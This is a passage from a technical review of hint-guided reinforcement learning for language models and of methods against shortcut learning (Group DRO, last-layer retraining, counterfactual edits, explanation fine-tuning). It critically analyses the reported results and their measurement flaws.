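Three of the four ways of giving hints did worse than giving none, even though the hints were abstract cues. Giving hints for every question lowered the score on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, by more than three points, probably because the model trained on prompts unlike those in the test and got help with questions it could have solved alone. The fourth way raised the score by about a point on MATH 500 and by 0.3 points on GPQA, a set of only 198 graduate-level science questions.

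Chen and colleagues also claim that hints raise the limit of what a model can do, not just how often it succeeds. Their evidence is the share of questions that the Llama model gets right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On GPQA, this share was about 64% after ordinary training, 69.7% after training with the model's own cues, and 95.2% with cues from o4-mini. But GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed at random would get close to 100% by this measure. A higher share could therefore mean that the model's answers had become more varied. On MATH 500, where guessing doesn't work, the untrained model already reached 96.4% and neither method raised it.

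The Qwen model's results on its training questions are better evidence. During NuRL, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once before seeing any hint rose from about 66% to 70%, while under ordinary training the share stayed near 66%. This shows that practice with hints improved the model's attempts without them, at least on questions from the same collection.

### Hint reliance

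NuRL's hints stay the same throughout training, and nobody checks how much the model depends on them. Xia and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Write P_h(τ) for the probability that the model produces the attempt τ when it has the hint, and P(τ) for the probability that it produces the same attempt from the question alone. The hint reliance of τ is

ρ(τ) = log P_h(τ) − log P(τ).

If the model would have written the same thing anyway, this is zero. If the attempt is plausible only with the hint, it is large. Let ρ be the average over correct attempts made with the hint, and let p_h and p be the model's success rates with and without it. The two rates are then related as follows:

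1. Among correct attempts, τ makes up a share P_h(τ)/p_h with the hint and P(τ)/p without it.
2. The log of P_h(τ)/P(τ) is therefore log(p_h/p) plus the log of the ratio of these two shares.
3. Averaging over correct attempts made with the hint turns the last term into a KL divergence between two distributions of correct attempts, so ρ = log(p_h/p) + KL.
4. A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ ≥ log(p_h/p), which rearranges to

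p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint. Its success rate without the hint is then at least 0.25 if ρ = 0.7, but this lower bound falls to 0.003 if ρ = 5.

Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound, but it describes the model at a single moment, not what happens after an update. The right-hand side can never exceed p, the model's existing success rate without the hint. If p is 1% and a hint raises success to 50%, ρ has to be at least log 50, or 3.9, however well the hint is written. So when the model can hardly solve a question alone, a hint can't have both low reliance and a large immediate benefit. If two hints lead to the same success rate, the bound is still a reason to prefer the one with lower reliance. Practicing solutions that the model might have found by itself seems more likely to help it find them later, but this is an intuition that needs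 experimental support.

### Training a second model to write hints

Their method, HiLL, trains a hint writer alongside the model that solves the problems. When all eight attempts at a question fail, the hint writer receives the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each. The hint writer's reward for a hint is

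(1 − p_h^8 − (1 − p_h)^8) · exp(−ρ̂/0.3),

where p_h is the success rate in those eight attempts. The first factor rewards hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures. The second penalizes reliance, unless the estimate ρ̂ is negative, in which case there is no penalty. A hint that gives away the answer is supposed to count as invalid and earn a fixed penalty.

To compute the estimate ρ̂, the training code divides the reliance of each attempt by its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), which avoids treating long solutions as more reliant than short ones. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, ρ = 5 becomes ρ̂ = 0.005. Putting ρ̂ into the bound, which is stated for ρ, would give a guaranteed success rate of almost 50% instead of 0.3%, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the quantity used in training.

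Dividing by length also makes the penalty weak against the most direct kind of copying. If a hint raises the probability of one number from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else, the reliance is 4.5. Spread over 1,000 tokens, this lowers the hint writer's reward by only 1.5%. A published example suggests that the problem is real. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint from HiLL, which Xia and colleagues present as conceptual, mentions "a result just above 25".

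The penalty seems to have changed the hints mostly as intended. They were shorter and contained fewer formulas. For a geometry problem about the path of a moving intersection point, HiLL suggested in 18 words using a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the penalty, the hint writer produced 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations. The short hint led to one success in eight attempts and the long one to three, as one would expect if lower reliance on hints means a smaller immediate benefit.

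The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints at test time. In SAGE, an earlier method, the model writes its own hints from the reference solution and tries up to three levels of help until an attempt succeeds.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Fixed hints from an outside model | 21.5% | 41.0% |
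| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, hints added 1.6 points over plain training, and the penalty for relying on them added another 1.5. The penalty's effect is better controlled, because both versions of HiLL come from the same study, whereas Xia and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and the other baselines from the SAGE paper. On the smaller model, the penalty added 0.9 points, and without it HiLL was no better than SAGE. Fixed hints from an outside model didn't help here, although cues from o4-mini had helped in NuRL. The source of a hint probably matters less than its content and timing.

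Reliance also rose steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it, which fits Xia and colleagues' explanation. The improvement extended beyond mathematics to two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, which were unlike the training problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.4% on them after plain training, 49.2% with hints and 51.0% with the penalty.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers tested the solver every 50 steps and reported the most accurate version, which tends to overstate the accuracy of any method whose results fluctuate. They also compared methods after the same number of steps, although each HiLL step took 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step on the larger model and 3.8 times as long on the smaller one, so some of the advantage over plain training may come from HiLL's additional attempts.

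### Fading the hints out

If hints help a model get started but leave it practicing on prompts unlike those it will see at test time, it makes sense to shrink them during training. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with partial solutions, which NuRL had found slightly worse than abstract cues. They selected problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost never solved and put the first half of a written solution into each prompt. After 100 training steps, they cut this to the first quarter and trained for another 1,900 steps.

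| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 53.1% |
| Half of the solution throughout | 60.3% |
| Half, then a quarter | 63.3% |

The benchmarks contained no hints. The ten-point gain is over the starting model, so it includes all the effects of reinforcement learning on hard problems, with or without hints. The three-point difference between the two schedules is more informative, because both used 2,000 steps. Using a smaller hint for most of the training made the model better at solving problems without hints. A further stage with no hints brought no more gain.

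The theory behind QuestA explains how training with a partial solution can help a model solve the whole problem. Suppose a solution has two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It then solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, and only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts, the number QuestA used per question, contain a success. If the prompt supplies the first step, the success rate rises to 1% and about 15% of groups contain a success, so training can make the second step reliable. Without the hint, the model still finds the first step only 1% of the time, but it can usually finish from there. It then solves the whole problem about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to learn from.

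This argument is mainly about how fast the model learns. It assumes that what the model learned after someone else's first step also works after its own, and it doesn't show that the model can eventually solve problems that it couldn't solve after longer training without hints. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model on hard problems without hints. It also became better at solving problems within a given number of attempts, but it learned much more slowly and was behind the model trained with hints throughout the training they plotted. On two sets of 30 contest problems, QuestA reduced the number that the model failed in all 32 attempts from five to two on one set and from six to three on the other. These new successes came without hints, but they are too few to show whether the model learned anything from the hints that it wouldn't have learned from extra training time.

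Another way to prepare a model for a missing hint is to randomly leave it out of some training attempts. In driving, this kind of dropout often failed because the history was always present on the road, so the policy could go on copying it. A hint withheld at test time can't be copied then, so the model does need to learn to act without it. But on a question the model can't yet solve alone, nearly all the attempts without a hint fail and so provide no solution to reinforce. NuRL's groups include a single attempt without a hint to keep all eight attempts from succeeding, which would also leave no training signal, but this doesn't solve the problem of hard questions.

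NuRL and HiLL both give hints only after every attempt at a question has failed, which avoids having to choose a schedule. As the model improves, it solves more questions without help and stops getting hints on them. But a question it never solves alone keeps its hint until the end of training, and a large share of the model's practice on such questions may still depend on help it won't have at test time.

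## Tests of methods for breaking the dependence on a hint

Weakening the link between hint and label in training can also test why a network fails. If it fails because it follows the hint, this change should restore its accuracy on examples where the hint conflicts with the label. It should also reduce in-distribution accuracy somewhat if the hint was useful there.

### Reweighting and a penalty on the features

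If the training data include the hint for every example, designers can simply count conflict examples more heavily. Write v for the hint. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each example the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

Reweighting multiplies each image's contribution to the loss by how often its label and hint would occur together if they were independent, divided by how often they actually do. In the reweighted data, the hint carries no information about the label. For ten digits and q = 0.99, a conflict image gets 891 times the weight of a matching one. In a set of 60,000 images, about 600 conflict images therefore carry 90% of the weight, so the network is in effect learning from a very small dataset. At q = 1 there are no conflict images to reweight.

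Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty. Their network turns an image x into features φ(x), and a classifier h predicts the label from those. For a label and a hint with two values each, training minimizes

Σ uᵢ · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ given v = 0, φ given v = 1),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. Here it compares the weighted distributions of the features for the two values of the hint, and it is zero only if they are the same. The adversarial stethoscope pursued the same goal with a second network.

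The penalty, too, needs the weights. At q = 0.9, most images with a given hint value belong to the same class, so any feature that identifies the class also differs between hint values. Without the weights, the penalty would suppress that feature.

In their most realistic test, Makar and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. The table shows average AUROC over five runs.

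| Training method | Test images like the training images | Sex unrelated to diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network is a poor baseline. Given how the researchers selected the images, predicting from sex alone would score about 0.86 in the first column, so a network at 0.71 had not learned the shortcut well. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer. Adding the penalty to the weights raised AUROC by 0.06 when sex was uninformative and lowered it by 0.01 otherwise. The full method's AUROC still fell by 0.10 between the two columns, so it probably relied on sex to some extent.

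In a bird classification task, the penalty improved results even when background and label were unrelated in training, because it leaves the network fewer irrelevant features to fit. Some of its benefit therefore doesn't come from correcting for a misleading hint. The method assumes that the hint and the label don't cause each other. If the hint carries information that will stay useful, the penalty removes that information.

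### Group-robust training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and hint. Their method, Group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The training algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when that group's loss is high. The network doesn't need to know the group at test time.

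They tested this on three tasks. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. In the CelebA task, the network predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, it classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither, and words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. The table gives in-distribution accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

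| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. A large network can memorize the conflict examples, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, leaving Group DRO nothing to rebalance. Stopping early prevents this but isn't enough by itself, since ordinary training with early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA.

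The large gains from combining the two support the explanation that these networks failed because they relied on the cue. The photographs contained enough information to classify most waterbirds on land, and the network used it once training gave that group enough weight. The combination lowered in-distribution accuracy by one to four points. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large network weights worked nearly as well as early stopping (84.6% in the worst group) and lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.7 points.

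### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method that takes less compute. It keeps the features of a network trained in the ordinary way and retrains only the last layer, on a smaller dataset with the same number of examples from each group. This can work only if the network has learned the real features and the problem is that its last layer gives the hint too much weight. If gradient starvation kept the network from learning those features, a new last layer can't recover them.

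In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared this method with four others under difficult conditions. Eight of their nine training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups. The cues included a watermark, the color cast of a hospital's tissue slides and, in the ninth set, the size of an ovarian follicle. For each set, they trained one ordinary network and used every method to correct it. The table shows each method's results averaged over the nine sets. Every method that needs group labels was given the true ones.

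| Correction | Average accuracy across the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction from the features (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalizing sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Adding edited images (CFKD) | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD creates new conflict examples. An image generator edits each picture just enough to change the biased network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. CFKD can therefore work even at q = 1, where none of the other methods apply.

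In Delzer and Bender's synthetic task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the label 98% of the time. The ordinary network scored 51.1%. CFKD changed only the last layer and reached 94.5%, so the network had already learned features of the square. Last-layer retraining on 32 balanced images reached only 52.1% because it had too little useful data. The ordinary network already classified all 32 images correctly, so they provided little signal for changing the last layer. On the follicles, with 372 balanced images, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

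The ranking is less reliable. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, and its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods didn't have. Group DRO started from the biased network instead of training from scratch, and last-layer retraining had to reuse old training images, although it works better with new ones. Most validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups, too few to choose settings reliably. CFKD also failed on one set of tissue slides, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

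Last-layer retraining also leaves the hint in the features. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the general point that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network's features ignore a spurious cue. The dependence could return if someone later fits another last layer on biased data.

### When nobody has recorded the hint

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three problems with group-based methods. The source of the group labels is often unclear, small groups represent their members poorly, and each additional cue splits the data into smaller groups. The digit task already has 100 groups, and at q = 0.999, about 60 conflict images would have to cover 90 of them.

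Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network. They got usable labels for only five of the nine training sets, even though they knew the cue. On the follicles, inferred labels reduced Group DRO's average group accuracy from 79.2% to 73.5%, barely above the uncorrected network's.

Another approach treats a first model's mistakes as likely conflict examples. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs group labels only for a small validation set. AFR retrains only the last layer, with more weight on examples the first model handled poorly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports results for both methods on four benchmarks. The averages are shown below.

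| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 61.2% |
| JTT | 87.8% | 77.4% |
| AFR | 89.2% | 78.6% |

These methods assume that the first model's mistakes are mostly on conflict examples. If the model has memorized the training set, or if every hint is right, its mistakes don't identify any conflict examples. If the labels are noisy, many of its mistakes are on mislabeled examples, and training the second model gives those examples more weight too.

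### Fitting the residual of a biased model

Sometimes designers know what kind of cue to expect. In language inference, for instance, a model that sees only the second of two sentences can't compare them, so any success it has must come from superficial cues. He, Zha and Wang proposed using such a model in 2019. Their method first trains the biased model and fixes it. It then trains the main model so that the two together fit the labels:

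log p(y) = log p_biased(y) + log p_main(y) + constant.

During training, the biased model already supplies the hint's contribution to the log-odds, so the main model cannot lower the loss by learning it too. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

However, the main model's gradients are weak. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the main model's gradient in a two-class task is about a fiftieth of what it would be without the biased model. At q = 1, it is almost zero. The method therefore largely discards the examples that the biased model gets right.

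Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested the assumption behind this, that an ordinary main model would use the same cues on those examples. They used one dataset on language inference and one on checking claims against evidence. One of their biased models saw only part of the input, and the other was very small. For examples that both the main and the biased model got right, they deleted one word at a time and measured how much each deletion changed each model's score for the correct answer. They used 1,000 hand-labeled cases to set how far apart two patterns of score changes had to be to count as different.

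The main model relied on clearly different words from the biased model in about a third of these examples in three of the four combinations, and in nearly half in the fourth. In one case, the biased model predicted a contradiction mainly because of the word "never", while the main model also used the word "worked" in the other sentence. So residual fitting probably wastes useful data. But Amirkhani and Pilehvar didn't measure how much this lowers accuracy, and they point out that the main model may have used a different shortcut.

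*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that invariant risk minimization requires training data from several environments in which the cue's reliability differs. The method suppresses relationships that don't support the same classifier in all of them. If hints are right 80% of the time in one batch and 95% in another, no single weight on the hint is best for both. If hints are equally reliable in every batch, the method can't distinguish the hint from a real feature. Makar and colleagues add that a flexible network can satisfy the method's training objective without becoming robust.

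### Explanations in the training data

People can often explain why an answer is right without knowing which shortcut a model might take. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write a short explanation before each answer. They selected 1,000 training examples for each task so that a cue, such as long sentences or a plural first noun, always matched the label. The test data lacked this correlation. The table shows accuracy averaged over four cues, and the parentheses give the accuracy of models trained without a planted cue.

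| Task | Answers only | Explanations and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 91.9% (97.0%) | 91.7% (95.6%) |
| Checking facts | 69.1% (84.2%) | 79.1% (85.0%) |
| Language inference | 71.4% (91.6%) | 84.4% (89.2%) |
| Detecting offensive posts | 67.9% (79.0%) | 70.4% (75.0%) |

Explanations helped most on the two tasks where the cue had hurt performance most. They can help even at q = 1 because the cue alone can predict the label but not the explanation, so the model has to use the rest of the text. The average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.384 to 0.167.

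Ludan and colleagues also shuffled the explanations among examples with the same label, so that they no longer fit the text. The average gain on two of the tasks fell from 10.25 points to 2.85. Most of the benefit therefore came from the explanations' content, but some came from training on longer outputs or something else unrelated to the evidence. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote after seeing ten human examples worked nearly as well as human ones.

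Without a planted cue, explanations lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model by 1.75 points on average and that of the smallest by 13.2. In a test with weaker cues, explanations improved accuracy only when the correlation between cue and label was above 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to q = 0.9 if the exceptions are evenly divided between the classes. Explanations can therefore reduce accuracy when the model is small or the shortcut is weak.

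### Masks over the relevant region

For images, experts can draw a mask that marks the region that matters. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of using these masks to make a network ignore everything else. Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the region. ActDiff shows the network whole images but penalizes it if scrambling the pixels outside the region changes its features. GradMask penalizes the network if its output is sensitive to those pixels.

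In one X-ray task, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one hospital. In another, 90% of the training images with pneumonia were taken from the same side, front or back. The test sets reversed these proportions. The table gives AUROC for each reversed test. Results in parentheses are for data that never contained the correlation.

| Training method | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
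| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 (0.93) | 0.20 (0.76) |
| Masked training | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.56 (0.50) |
| ActDiff | 0.73 (0.63) | 0.68 (0.60) |
| GradMask | 0.74 (0.94) | 0.49 (0.75) |

Masks helped when the cue reversed, especially for pneumonia, where the ordinary network did much worse than guessing. Without a misleading cue, the masks usually made the network worse. A hospital may see smaller gains, because the researchers chose their settings using validation images with the correlation already reversed, and such images are often unavailable in practice.

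The researchers made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output and measured their overlap with the masks, expecting better networks to rely more on the marked region. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap score fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.17, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. A heat map that matches the mask is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut. One likely reason is that some cues, such as a hospital's typical image contrast, appear throughout the image, including inside the mask.

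### Making the hint a target

Designers can drop the hint at random or train the network to predict it as an auxiliary output. Predicting the hint improved accuracy in new regions in Xie and colleagues' satellite tasks, but a network may not learn much from a hint that it only has to predict.

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies a network trained both to sort 16 numbers and to predict hints that describe each step of insertion sort, a method that moves one number at a time into place. The network learned to sort largely without using the hints. During training, the loss on the final answer fell quickly, but the loss on the hints hardly changed. When the researchers read out the network's answer after four steps, it was already fully sorted for 32 of 64 sequences, while insertion sort needed at least 14 steps.

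They then built a network that could pass only a few predefined states from one step to the next, which forced it to follow the steps of insertion sort. After training on sequences of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 numbers. But it needed an extra training target, whether the current number had reached its place, and without it the network sorted no sequences correctly, even at length 16. Predicting hints can therefore work very well when the answer depends on them, but here they had to build much of the algorithm into the network. They tested only the new network on longer sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the first one lost by ignoring its hints.

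The table lists the main methods, what each requires, and where each has worked and failed.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Best evidence | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and feature penalty | Hint for every example | Pneumonia AUROC with sex uninformative: 0.75, against 0.69 with weights alone | Impossible at q = 1 |
| Group DRO | Hint for every example | Waterbirds, worst group: 60.0% → 86.0% | Network memorizes small groups |
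| Last-layer retraining | Hint for a balanced set | Follicles, group average: 72.5% → 82.7% | Little gain from 32 reused images |
| Edited images (CFKD) | A teacher who can judge the edits | Squares, group average: 51.1% → 94.5% | No gain on one set of tissue slides |
| JTT | Hint for a small validation set | Four benchmarks, worst group: 61.2% → 77.4% | Depends on the first model's mistakes |
| Residual fitting | General form of the cue | Theory: main model has no reason to learn the cue | Discards useful examples |
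| Explanations | Reasons for each answer | Language inference: 71.4% → 84.4% | Small models lose accuracy |
| Masks | Relevant region of each image | Pneumonia AUROC, reversed cue: 0.20 → 0.68 | Often harmful without a misleading cue |
| Hint as a target | Hint for training examples | Sorting with one added target: 0% → 100% | Network can ignore the hints |
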